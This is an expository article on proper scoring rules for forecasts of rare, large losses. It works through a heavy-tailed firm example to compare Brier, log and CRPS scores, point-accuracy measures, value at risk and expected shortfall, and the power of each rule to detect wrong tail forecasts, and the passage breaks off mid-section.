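# Proper scoring rules for forecasts of rare, large losses

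## What does it mean to score a forecast of losses?

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by turning the forecast and the eventual outcome into one number. People compare forecasters by averaging their scores over many occasions. Meteorologists developed the early rules to check weather forecasts, and forecasters of floods, epidemics and financial risk now use them too. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe.

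Forecasts of losses are hard to make and to score. In most years a firm or its insurer has no serious losses, but a few very large ones can make up much of the total cost. A record of ordinary length may therefore include very few of the losses that matter most. This has long been a problem with floods and earthquakes, and it may well be one with AI incidents, meaning events in which the use or failure of an AI system causes or contributes to harm.

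### One firm, three forecasts

Take a firm that has a 2% chance each year of a loss above $10 million. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that in the other 98% of years it loses nothing. A point forecast of next year's loss would be a single number, such as the mean. A distributional forecast gives a probability to every possible size of the loss. For this firm it can take the form of a formula for the chance that the loss L exceeds x million dollars, for any x from 10 upwards:

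P(L > x) = 0.02 × (10/x)^(1/γ)

The true value of γ is 2/3, which makes the exponent 1.5. Each tenfold increase in the size of the loss then divides its chance by about 32. The firm's chance of losing more than $100 million in a year is 0.06%, or about once in 1,600 years, and its chance of losing more than $1 billion is 0.002%. Losses above $10 million average $30 million, so the mean over all years is 2% of that, or $0.6 million. Nearly a third of this mean comes from losses above $100 million.

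The density of a forecast at a given loss is the probability per million dollars around that point. Just above $10 million the density is 0.003, so the chance of a loss between $10 million and $11 million is a little under 0.3%. A quantile is the amount that the loss stays below with a stated probability. The firm's 99.9% quantile is $74 million, which means that losses exceed $74 million in only one year in a thousand. The tail is the part of the distribution that describes the largest losses, here those above $10 million. The tail index, γ, measures how slowly the chance of exceeding a given loss falls as that loss increases. A larger index means a heavier tail, and the mean is infinite when the index is 1 or above.

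Suppose two forecasters both have the 2% right but disagree about γ. One assumes a lighter tail (γ = 1/3) and the other a heavier one (γ = 0.8).

| | Lighter (γ = 1/3) | True (γ = 2/3) | Heavier (γ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss above $10 million | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Above $100 million | 0.002% | 0.063% | 0.11% |
| Above $1 billion | 0.000002% | 0.002% | 0.0063% |
| 99.9% quantile | $27 million | $74 million | $110 million |
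| Mean loss per year | $0.3 million | $0.6 million | $1.0 million |

Up to $10 million the three forecasts are identical, and all three have a median of zero. At $1 billion the lighter forecast is too low by a factor of a thousand. An insurer who priced cover for the firm at the lighter forecast's mean would, in the long run, collect half of what it paid out. A good score should reveal an error like that. Scoring reports of the tail index γ directly cannot do this, because *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that γ is not elicitable, meaning that no score makes its true value the uniquely best report.

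### Grading a yes-or-no forecast

It helps to begin with a single question: will the loss exceed $10 million? Let r be the probability that the forecaster reports, and let y be 1 if the loss occurs and 0 if it does not. Two scores for this case are, with lower values better:

Brier score = (r − y)²

Log score = −ln r if y = 1, and −ln(1 − r) if y = 0

If a forecaster reports a 2% chance of a loss, a year without a loss gives a Brier score of 0.0004 and a log score of 0.02. A year with a loss gives a Brier score of 0.96 and a log score of 3.91.

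Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where verification had been a matter of dispute for half a century. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters found it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect their score than to analyse the weather. They hedged, or played the system. He wanted a scheme that gave them no reason to. (His original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern version.)

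Many natural-looking formulas fail his test. Suppose the penalty is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever did not happen. A forecaster who believes the chance of a loss is 2% and reports 2% expects a penalty of 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.02, or 0.039. The same forecaster expects a penalty of only 0.02 by reporting zero, so the rule rewards people for denying rare risks altogether. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss this rule as the linear score and show that its version for densities fails in a similar way, by encouraging forecasters to concentrate probability on the outcomes they think most likely.

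Propriety rules such incentives out. Write S(P, Q) for the expected score of someone who reports the distribution P when the outcome follows Q. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it, a scoring rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P and Q are the same. Under a rule that is merely proper, some dishonest report may do as well as the honest one. Under a strictly proper rule every departure from one's belief has an expected cost. The size of that cost, S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q), goes by the name of divergence.

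For a yes-or-no event the proof takes a line for each score. Let p be the forecaster's true belief and r the report.

- Brier: the expected score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest only at r = p.
- Log: the expected score −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r) has the slope (r − p)/(r(1 − r)), so it falls until r reaches p and rises afterwards.

Neither line depends on p being moderate. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, whether the risk is 2% or 0.002%, but the proof doesn't establish how much they lose by reporting a different one.

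Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the inequality, in 1956. Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy seem to have introduced the word "proper" in 1968. In their 2007 review, which became the field's standard reference, Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea to I. J. Good.

### Grading the whole distribution

The log score also comes from Good. In *Rational Decisions* (1992), a reprint of a 1952 paper, Good offered a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and noted its connection with information theory. The log score extends easily from yes-or-no events to amounts by replacing the probability of the event with p(y), the forecast's density at the observed outcome y.

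Log score = −ln p(y)

Scoring the firm's forecast requires one adjustment, because the forecast puts a probability of 0.98 on a loss of exactly zero. Gneiting and Raftery point out that rainfall forecasts have the same feature. The score uses that probability for a year without a loss and the density for any other year. The density depends on the unit of money, so switching from millions of dollars to dollars adds the same constant to every forecaster's score for a loss year. Scores are therefore meaningful only as differences between forecasters on the same outcomes.

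Choosing the model with the lowest average log score on past data is the same as maximum likelihood, the most common method of fitting a distribution. Anyone who has fitted a loss model by maximum likelihood has therefore used a proper scoring rule, perhaps without calling it that.

The log score looks at the density at one point and ignores how much probability lies nearby. That struck James Matheson and Robert Winkler as a defect. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, built a rule without it from the yes-or-no case. Pick a cutoff u, ask for the probability that the outcome falls at or below u, and apply the Brier score. A forecaster who does not know which cutoff the examiner will pick has to report an honest probability for every one of them. The payoff would still depend on the arbitrary choice of u, so Matheson and Winkler added up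 the scores over all cutoffs. Their journal article of 1976, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, is the usual reference for the result, the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of a loss of x or less, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the actual loss y was x or less and 0 otherwise. The score is in the same unit as the loss, in this case millions of dollars, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error.

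Matheson and Winkler also showed why honesty pays under this rule. If the forecaster believes F and reports R, the expected CRPS is

∫ (R(x) − F(x))² dx + ∫ F(x)(1 − F(x)) dx.

The report affects only the first integral, which is zero when R equals F and positive for any other distribution. The CRPS is strictly proper only among distributions with a finite mean, a condition that matters for losses. When the mean is infinite, the second integral is also infinite, and every report has the same infinite expected score. All three forecasts for the firm have a tail index below 1, so their means are finite.

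In a year without a loss, the true forecast gets a log score of −ln 0.98, or 0.02. The CRPS squares the forecast chance of a loss above x and integrates over x. That chance is 0.02 at every x from 0 to 10, which contributes 10 × 0.02², or 0.004. The part above 10 contributes another 0.002, so the total is 0.006, or $6,000.

Now suppose the year's loss is $100 million. The density there is 0.003 × (10/100)^2.5, about 0.0000095 per million dollars, and minus its logarithm is 11.57. In the CRPS, every cutoff below $100 million now counts against the forecast, because the forecaster was nearly certain that the loss would not exceed that cutoff. The cutoffs from $0 to $10 million contribute 10 × 0.98², or 9.60, those from $10 million to $100 million contribute 89.45, and the rest add almost nothing, so the score is 99.06. The same steps for the rival forecasts give the following table, in which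 the Brier score is for whether the loss exceeds $10 million.

| Outcome and score | Lighter (γ = 1/3) | True (γ = 2/3) | Heavier (γ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss: log score | 0.0202 | 0.0202 | 0.0202 |
| No loss: Brier score | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| No loss: CRPS | 0.0048 | 0.0060 | 0.0067 |
| $100 million: log score | 14.33 | 11.57 | 11.17 |
| $100 million: Brier score | 0.9604 | 0.9604 | 0.9604 |
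| $100 million: CRPS | 99.41 | 99.06 | 98.91 |

In every row, another forecast scores at least as well as the true one. The forecasts all get the same Brier score because they give the same probability of a loss above the cutoff it uses. The heavier forecast has the best log score and the best CRPS after a $100 million loss, and the lighter one has the best CRPS after a quiet year. The lighter forecast also has the best log score after a modest loss of $12 million, at 5.85, compared with 6.26 for the true forecast and 6.40 for the heavier one.

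This is consistent with propriety, which is a claim about expected scores. The true forecast scores best on average, over enough years for losses of every size to occur in their proper proportions. Ten years is usually too short for that, because this firm has an 82% chance of having no losses in that time. If it has none, all three forecasters get the same log score, and the one who underestimates the tail gets the best CRPS.

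Propriety also does not determine how a score ranks two forecasts that are both wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. In practice every forecast of a tail is wrong to some degree, so whether the lighter or the heavier forecast ranks higher may depend on the score used.

### Calibration and sharpness

An average score combines two qualities of forecasts, calibration and sharpness. Forecasts are calibrated if their probabilities match the frequencies later observed. For example, of all the firm-years given a 2% chance of a large loss, about 2% should have one. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) argues that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest forecasts that are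 still calibrated.

Calibration alone is too easy a test. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have matched the observed frequency exactly without indicating when rain was more likely. That forecaster would score 0.42 on Brier's original scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which varied with the occasion, scored 0.19.

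Gneiting and colleagues made the same point about whole distributions with a simulation. On each of 10,000 occasions, the computer drew a number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 to represent the current state of the weather. It then drew the outcome from a normal distribution centred on that number, also with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew the current state and reported the second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run pattern and reported a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every time. The usual calibration check takes the probability that each forecast gave to values at or below the outcome, and tests whether these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters passed, as did two others whose forecasts had built-in errors. A proper score does separate the ideal forecaster from the climatological one,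 whose expected CRPS values are 0.56 and 0.80 respectively.

The same thing happens with rare losses, on a smaller scale. Suppose an insurer covers many firms, and half of them have a 0.5% chance of a large loss while the other half have a 3.5% chance. The average is the familiar 2%. Consider the expected Brier scores of three forecasters:

- One reports zero for every firm. These forecasts are as sharp as forecasts can be, and miscalibrated. The expected score is 0.0200.
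- One reports 2% for every firm. These are calibrated and say nothing about which firms are risky. The expected score is 0.0196.
- One can tell the two kinds of firm apart and reports 0.5% or 3.5% accordingly. The expected score is 0.0194.

Waghmare and Ziegel describe the general pattern behind these numbers. The expected value of a proper score equals a term for the uncertainty of the outcome, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, which is the ability to tell one case from another. The uncertainty here is 0.0196, and no forecaster can reduce it. Reporting zero adds a penalty of 0.0004, and knowing which firms are risky subtracts about 0.0002. Both adjustments go in the right direction, but the expected Brier score of a forecaster who always reports zero is only about 3% worse than that of one who knows which firms are risky.

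## What do point-accuracy measures reward?

The Brier score only slightly penalizes a forecaster for always reporting zero, and under some of the usual measures for point forecasts, zero is the best possible report. Each measure has its own best report, which a forecaster can work out from the formula. For losses like the firm's, these best reports differ widely.

### The best single number

Absolute error is the distance between the report r and the actual loss. In 98% of years the firm loses nothing and the error is r. In the other 2% the loss averages $30 million. For any report from zero to $10 million, the expected absolute error in millions is therefore

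0.98r + 0.02(30 − r) = 0.6 + 0.96r.

This is lowest at r = 0. Reporting zero gives an expected error of $0.6 million, and reporting the true mean gives $1.18 million, almost twice as much. In general, the median minimizes expected absolute error. Raising the report by a dollar adds a dollar to the error when the outcome is lower and removes a dollar when it is higher, so the expected error is lowest where the two are equally likely. All three forecasters put the median at zero, so they would all report zero and have identical errors every year, however large the loss.

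Under squared error, the best report is the mean of the true forecast, $0.6 million. But the firm's losses have infinite variance, as they do whenever γ is 1/2 or more, so the expected squared error is infinite for every report. The mean is best only when two reports are compared on the same outcomes. The squared error of a report of r minus that of a report of 0.6 then has a finite expected value, (r − 0.6)².

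For the lighter forecast, whose mean is $0.3 million, the difference averages 0.09 a year. The lower report scores better by 0.27 in a quiet year and worse by about 60 in a year with a $100 million loss. Such averages settle slowly. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) state that when γ is about 0.88, a sample mean needs 10¹⁴ observations to become as reliable as the mean of 30 draws from a normal distribution. The firm's γ of 2/3 is milder, but Taleb and his coauthors would still treat its mean as impossible to forecast in practice.

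Hit-or-miss accuracy, familiar from AI benchmarks, depends only on whether the report was right. A report of zero is right in 98% of years. When the outcome can take only separate values, the best report under this measure is the most likely value, the mode. On a continuous scale, exact hits almost never happen. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, prove that no score can elicit the mode of a continuous density, even if the density has only one peak. If examiners allow a margin of error instead, the best report is the midpoint of the most probable range of that width, as Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*.

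The measures are easier to compare when the loss cannot be zero. Suppose the firm has just had a loss above $10 million, but nobody knows its final size. The table gives the report each forecaster should make under six measures, in millions of dollars. Absolute percentage error divides the error by the actual loss, and relative error divides it by the forecast.

| Measure | Best report | Lighter (γ = 1/3) | True (γ = 2/3) | Heavier (γ = 0.8) |
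|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss, within $5 million | Midpoint of the likeliest range | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Absolute percentage error | Median, after weighting losses by 1/size | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Absolute error | Median | 13 | 16 | 17 |
| Squared error | Mean | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Relative error | Median, after weighting losses by size | 14 | 40 | 160 |
| Pinball loss at 90% | 90% quantile | 22 | 46 | 63 |

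Forecasters whose means differ by a factor of more than three give almost the same answer under the first three measures. Businesses often use absolute percentage error, although it tends to favour forecasts that are much too low. In three surveys that Gneiting cites, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used it.

### Consistent scoring functions

Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset to show what can happen when forecasters don't know which measure the examiner will use. A "statistician" knew the process and reported the true mean for each day, while an "optimist" always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had the lowest absolute error by a narrow margin and the lowest absolute percentage error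 by a wide one, and the optimist had the lowest relative error.

The statistician had answered a question about the mean, and three of the four measures graded a different question. Gneiting's remedy is to tell forecasters the scoring function in advance, or else to name the summary they should report and use a score that fits it. A scoring function S(x, y) grades a single number x against an outcome y. It is consistent for a summary if the true value t of that summary satisfies

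E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)] for every report x,

and strictly consistent if only the true value achieves the minimum. A summary is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function. Means and quantiles are elicitable. The variance is not.

Squared error is one of a whole family of consistent scores for the mean. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, under mild conditions, they all have the form

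S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where φ is a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards. Squared error corresponds to φ(x) = x². A function that rises more slowly gets rid of the infinite expectations. With φ(x) = x^1.2, the expected score is 1.043 for the firm's true mean, 1.066 for the lighter forecast's mean and 1.065 for the heavier one's. This does not speed up the grading, though. The gap between two forecasters' scores still grows in proportion to the loss, so a few large losses still decide the result.

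Gneiting shows that any consistent scoring function also yields a proper scoring rule for whole distributions when it is applied to the required summary of each forecast. Such a rule is usually not strictly proper, because two distributions with the same summary always get the same score. Absolute error is proper but not strictly proper, and it always gives our three forecasters the same score.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

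A high quantile is more informative to ask for than a median, and the pinball loss is a consistent score for it. At the 99.9% level, the penalty is 0.1 cents for each dollar by which the report exceeds the outcome and 99.9 cents for each dollar by which it falls short. The expected penalty is lowest when only one outcome in a thousand lies above the report, which for this firm happens at $74 million. The expected pinball loss there is $220,000, compared with $269,000 for the lighter forecast's $27 million and $230,000 for the heavier forecast's $110 million, so the score does separate the three. At any level below 98%, however, the best report is zero again.

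Banks call a high quantile of their losses the value at risk. It doesn't measure how bad the losses beyond it are, so a firm that could never lose more than $75 million might have the same value at risk as this one. Expected shortfall measures the losses beyond the quantile by taking their mean. At the 99.9% level, it is $41 million under the lighter forecast, $221 million under the true one and $549 million under the heavier one.

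Unfortunately, expected shortfall is not elicitable. Gneiting's proof rests on a condition that Osband set out in 1985. If the same report is best under two distributions, it must also be best under any mixture of them, because its expected score under the mixture is just a weighted average of two scores that are already as low as possible. Expected shortfall fails this test, as an example at the 90% level shows:

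- Firm A is certain to lose $10 million, so its worst 10% of outcomes average $10 million.
- Firm B has a 5% chance of losing $20 million and otherwise loses nothing. Half of its worst 10% is $20 million and half is zero, which also averages $10 million.
- Toss a coin to decide which firm one faces. The worst 10% now consists of a 2.5% chance of $20 million and a 7.5% chance of $10 million, which averages $12.5 million.

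If a score made $10 million the best report for both firms, it would also make $10 million the best report after the coin toss, even though that report is wrong there.

The difficulty comes from the quantile, which shifts when the distributions mix. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) points out that once the quantile is fixed, expected shortfall is an ordinary mean. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that a score can elicit the two together. To see how, let q be the reported 99.9% quantile and L the loss, and define

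A = q + 1000 × max(L − q, 0).

The expected value of A is lowest when q is the true quantile, and that lowest value is exactly the expected shortfall. For the firm it is $221 million at the true quantile, $270 million at the lighter forecast's quantile and $231 million at the heavier one's. If s is the reported expected shortfall, one suitable joint score is

A/s + ln s.

For a given q, the expected score is lowest when s equals the expected value of A. The best pair of reports is therefore the true quantile and the true expected shortfall. The expected score is 6.40 for the true forecast, 6.73 for the heavier one and 10.34 for the lighter one.

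Forecasters therefore have to submit both value at risk and expected shortfall when their risk estimates are graded. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) stresses that only the pairs can be compared. A regulator can still test a single bank's expected shortfall for error, since this test doesn't depend on elicitability. But Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, show why passing such a test is weak evidence. They reused the ideal and "climatological" forecasters from the calibration simulation. When the climatological forecaster was the bank, the traditional tests tended to accept its model even though the regulator had a better one. Scoring the two models against each other revealed the difference.

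### What a yes-or-no forecast leaves out

All three forecasts get the same Brier score at the $10 million cutoff. But if a loss occurs, its mean size is $15 million under the lighter forecast, $30 million under the true one and $50 million under the heavier one.

Nassim Taleb makes a general argument from this gap in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019). He compares the expected loss from outcomes above a threshold K with K times the probability of exceeding it, a shortcut that treats every loss above K as if it were only just above K. For a normal distribution, the shortcut becomes accurate far into the tail. The true figure is 1.36 times the shortcut at the one-in-ten level and 1.06 times at the one-in-10,000 level, and the ratio tends to 1. For heavy tails, the ratio tends to 1/(1 − γ) instead. This formula holds exactly for the firm's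 tail, so the ratio is 3 at every threshold from $10 million up. At $10 million, the shortcut gives $0.2 million a year, while the true figure is $0.6 million. The ratio would be 1.5 under the lighter forecast and 5 under the heavier one, and no yes-or-no forecast at a single cutoff contains the information needed to choose between these ratios.

The probability and the expected loss can move in opposite directions. Taleb's example is a lognormal distribution (one where the logarithm of the amount is normally distributed) that spreads out while its mean stays fixed. As the standard deviation of the logarithm rises from 1 to 3, the chance of exceeding the mean falls from 31% to 7%, but the share of the mean that comes from those outcomes rises from 69% to 93%. Taleb also describes how the bank Morgan Stanley positioned itself in 2007 to profit from a fall in the property market. The bank was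 right about the fall, but its position would gain in a mild decline and lose in a severe one, and it lost $10 billion.

Taleb mainly criticises forecasting tournaments, where people compete for the best Brier scores on yes-or-no questions about politics and economics. The US intelligence community sponsored a series of these tournaments, and the "superforecasting" research programme of Philip Tetlock and his colleagues won them by wide margins. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that the tournaments were never meant to measure tails. The organisers chose questions that would be settled soon and had a 10% to 90% chance of a yes. To assess the risk of a war that kills millions, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers would ask for whole distributions and use a rule such as the log score. They also concede that their methods for improving forecasts may lose their power as events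 get rarer.

The mathematics behind this reply appears in a rejoinder from Taleb's own side. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected loss from outcomes above K as

K × P(L > K) + ∫ P(L > x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards.

For the firm at $10 million, the first term is $0.2 million and the second is $0.4 million. They say binary forecasts miss the second term, which is true of a forecast at a single threshold. But that term consists entirely of yes-or-no probabilities at higher thresholds. A forecaster who supplies all of those has supplied the expected loss, and the CRPS scores every one of them. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) applies a rougher version of the same idea to banking, checking expected shortfall indirectly by testing value at risk at several levels.

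A full distribution also deals with the Morgan Stanley problem, because it gives the expected value of any payoff. Suppose an insurer covers the part of the firm's annual loss between $50 million and $100 million. The 2% that all three forecasts share doesn't help the insurer choose a price, because the expected payout is about $3,000 a year under the lighter forecast, $52,000 under the true one and $85,000 under the heavier one.

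The reply seems to answer Taleb's point about the ratio, but it leaves two of his other objections unanswered. One is that matching an open-ended payoff takes an infinite series of yes-or-no bets. A formula for the tail can supply infinitely many probabilities, but a list of separate questions has to end somewhere. If the list for this firm ended at a threshold of $1 billion, it would miss 7% of the expected loss under the true forecast and 25% under the heavier one.

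Small errors in probability can also become large errors in money. The firm's loss exceeds $74 million with probability 0.001 and $342 million with probability 0.0001. Confusing those two probabilities at a given threshold adds less than one millionth to the expected Brier score there. Taleb and colleagues, in their paper on point forecasts, add that a distribution built only from past outcomes leaves out the extremes that have not yet happened. They prefer to estimate the tail index and extrapolate from it. This is good advice for building a distributional forecast, but no score can elicit the index itself, and outcomes that could check the extrapolation are slow to arrive, since this firm loses more than $1 billion only about once in 50,000 years.

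## How hard does each proper rule punish an error in the tail?

The expected penalty for an error in the tail depends on the scoring rule, and it differs very widely between rules when events are rare.

### The expected cost of a wrong forecast

The expected cost is the divergence, the forecaster's expected score minus that of an honest report. For a yes-or-no event with true probability p and reported probability r, the subtraction gives

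Brier: (r − p)²

Log: p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

For whole distributions, let F be the true distribution with density f, and R the report with density r. The costs are then

Log: ∫ f(y) ln(f(y)/r(y)) dy

CRPS: ∫ (R(x) − F(x))² dx

The log-score penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It averages the logarithm of the ratio f/r, while the CRPS penalty adds up squared differences between probabilities.

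Take an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, which a forecaster reports as 1 in 10,000. The Brier cost is 0.0009², or 0.00000081. A forecaster who reports 50.09% when the truth is 50% pays exactly the same. Under the log score, the cost is

0.001 × ln 10 + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9999) = 0.00230 − 0.00090 = 0.00140.

Under the log score, the penalty for reporting 50.09% instead of 50% is only 0.0000016. The penalty for understating the rare risk tenfold is nearly 900 times as large. The table lists the penalties for other reports about the same event, in millionths.

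| Report, when the truth is 1 in 1,000 | Brier cost | Log cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.00 | infinite |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.81 | 1,403 |
| 1 in 500 | 1.00 | 307 |
| 1 in 100 | 81 | 6,738 |

Reporting a tenth of the true risk is better than doubling it under the Brier score, but far worse under the log score. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) use a true probability close to estimates for a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck in 2009. They point out that a forecast of zero beats every forecast above twice the true probability under the Brier score. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that the two rules rank such underestimates and overestimates in opposite orders over a range of errors.

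However, the log score sometimes penalizes overstatement more than understatement. Suppose the true probability is 0.001. Reporting 0.0001 raises the expected penalty about five times as much as reporting 0.0019, which is equally far from the truth. But reporting 0.01, which is wrong by the same factor as 0.0001, raises it about five times as much as reporting 0.0001 does, because the higher report gets a slightly worse score on each of the many occasions when nothing happens.

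Suppose many people rely on the forecast, and each takes a precaution when the probability exceeds a personal cutoff c. Reporting 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 misleads only people whose cutoffs lie between those two numbers. According to *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation of the software package scoringrules, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of the mistakes made at each cutoff. The Brier score weights all cutoffs equally, while the log score weights each by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a cutoff of 50% and about 2,000 at 1 in 2,000.

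Even under the log score, the expected penalty for understating a probability tenfold shrinks as events get rarer. It is roughly proportional to the true probability p, so forecasting 1 in 10 million when the true probability is 1 in a million carries an expected penalty of 0.0000014. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is proportional to p².

### How many questions it takes

A penalty hundreds of times larger does not necessarily make a rule better at detecting bad forecasts, because the rule's scores also vary more by chance. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) defines the statistical power of a scoring rule as how often a test based on the rule detects a wrong forecast at a given sample size. A simple way to compare power is to count the independent questions needed before the true forecast's expected lead over the wrong one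 is twice the lead's standard deviation.

Let D₁ be the wrong forecast's score minus the true one's when the event happens, and D₀ the same difference when it does not. Serafini and colleagues give the mean and variance of the difference on one question, which in this notation are

mean = D₀ + p(D₁ − D₀), variance = p(1 − p)(D₁ − D₀)².

Over n questions the expected lead grows in proportion to n and its standard deviation in proportion to √n. The lead therefore reaches two standard deviations at n = 4 × variance/mean². For the report of 1 in 10,000:

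- Log score: D₁ is ln 10 = 2.3026 and D₀ is −0.0009. The variance is 0.00530 and the mean 0.001403, so n is about 10,800.
- Brier score: D₁ − D₀ is 0.0018. The variance is 0.00000000324 and the mean 0.00000081, so n is about 19,700.

The Brier score needs less than twice as many questions as the log score, although its penalty is more than 1,700 times smaller. On average, those questions would include about 11 events for the log score and 20 for the Brier score.

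The ratio is this modest because both rules use the same information. Serafini and colleagues show that when every question has the same probability, the number of events is the only part of the data that affects the gap between two forecasters' scores. The main difference between the rules is how many events it takes for the higher forecast to score better. In 10,000 questions, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 gets a better log score than a forecast of 1 in 10,000 if there are at least four events, and a better Brier score if there are at least six. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the correct forecast gets the better log score about 99% of the time and the better Brier score 93% of the time. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the wrong forecast gets the better log score about 2% of the time and the better Brier score only 0.06% of the time.

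Smaller disagreements between forecasts are harder to settle. Serafini and colleagues compared forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000 over 10,000 cells of an earthquake map, and expressed a preference only when a confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero. Under either rule, they preferred the higher forecast only if there were more than 12 events, and the lower one only if there were fewer than two. If the higher forecast were correct, 10 events would be expected, so the most likely result would be no preference.

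The log score's advantage also varies with the forecasts. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) measured how often each score ranked a perfect forecaster above an imperfect one. The log score usually did better than the Brier score, but in one match it did worse when there were very few forecasts.

### How many losses it takes

The same calculation works for the size of a loss. Suppose the firm has had a loss of x million, with x above 10, and let t = ln(x/10). With the firm's tail, t follows an exponential distribution whose mean and standard deviation both equal the true γ, 2/3. If a rival forecast uses γ′ instead of γ, its log score minus the true forecast's is

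ln(γ′/γ) + (1/γ′ − 1/γ) × t.

For the lighter forecast, the difference is −0.693 + 1.5t. Its mean is −0.693 + 1 = 0.307 and its standard deviation is 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, so the expected lead reaches two standard deviations after (2/0.307)², or about 43, losses. For the heavier forecast, the difference is 0.182 − 0.25t, with a mean of 0.0157 and a standard deviation of 0.167, so the expected lead takes (0.333/0.0157)², or about 450, losses to reach two standard deviations.

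The heavier forecast is much harder to reject because its γ is only 20% too high, but its mean annual loss is two thirds too high. An error that greatly affects the price of insurance can therefore have little effect on the log score. If 1,000 firms like this one each had an independent 2% chance of a loss every year, they would take about two years to produce 43 losses and more than 22 years to produce 450.

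The CRPS gives a different pattern. The table applies both scores to the size of the loss, given that it exceeds $10 million.

| | Lighter (γ = 1/3) | Heavier (γ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Log cost per loss | 0.307 | 0.0157 |
| Losses needed, log score | 43 | 450 |
| CRPS cost per loss | $1.29 million | $0.24 million |
| Losses needed, CRPS | 63 | 390 |

The log score rejects the lighter forecast sooner, and the CRPS the heavier one. This fits *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025), which proves that many proper rules penalize errors in one direction more than equal errors in the other. If the outcome is normal and two forecasts have the right mean, the log score favours one with double the true variance over one with half, while the CRPS favours the one with half.

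The CRPS penalizes a forecast that doubles every loss exactly twice as much, on average, as one that halves every loss, whatever the true distribution. The expected penalty for an error is the squared difference between the forecast and true cumulative distribution functions, integrated over loss size, so it stays the same if the forecast and the truth swap places. After that swap, the doubling error becomes a halving error with every loss measured on a scale twice as long, which doubles the integral.

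Buchweitz and colleagues prove that, for Pareto tails like those in the running example, the log score penalizes a tail that is too light more than one that is too heavy by the same factor. The heavier forecast in the example has a γ 1.2 times the true value. A forecast that was too light by the same factor would have a γ of 0.556. The log score would penalize this lighter forecast more than the heavier one (0.0177 per loss, compared with 0.0157), but the CRPS would penalize it less ($0.15 million, compared with $0.24 million). The two rules would therefore rank the forecasts in opposite orders, even with unlimited data.

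Such reversals also happen in practice. Buchweitz and colleagues re-ranked the leading entrants in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, a collection of forecasts of pandemic deaths, and found that one model rose from sixth place under the log score to second under the CRPS. In most cases, both there and in a contest to forecast retail sales, entrants with unusually wide forecasts ranked at least as high under the log score as under the CRPS. The choice of rule also matters for fitting models. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) fine-tuned two AI models that make predictions from tables of data, and found that the models' performance depended on the proper score used in training.

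### What happens after an enormous loss

Expected costs hide what a single enormous loss does to the scores. For the CRPS, the effect on the gap between two forecasters is limited. At any one threshold x, the difference between their Brier scores is

(R(x) − F(x)) × (R(x) + F(x) − 2 × 1{y ≤ x}),

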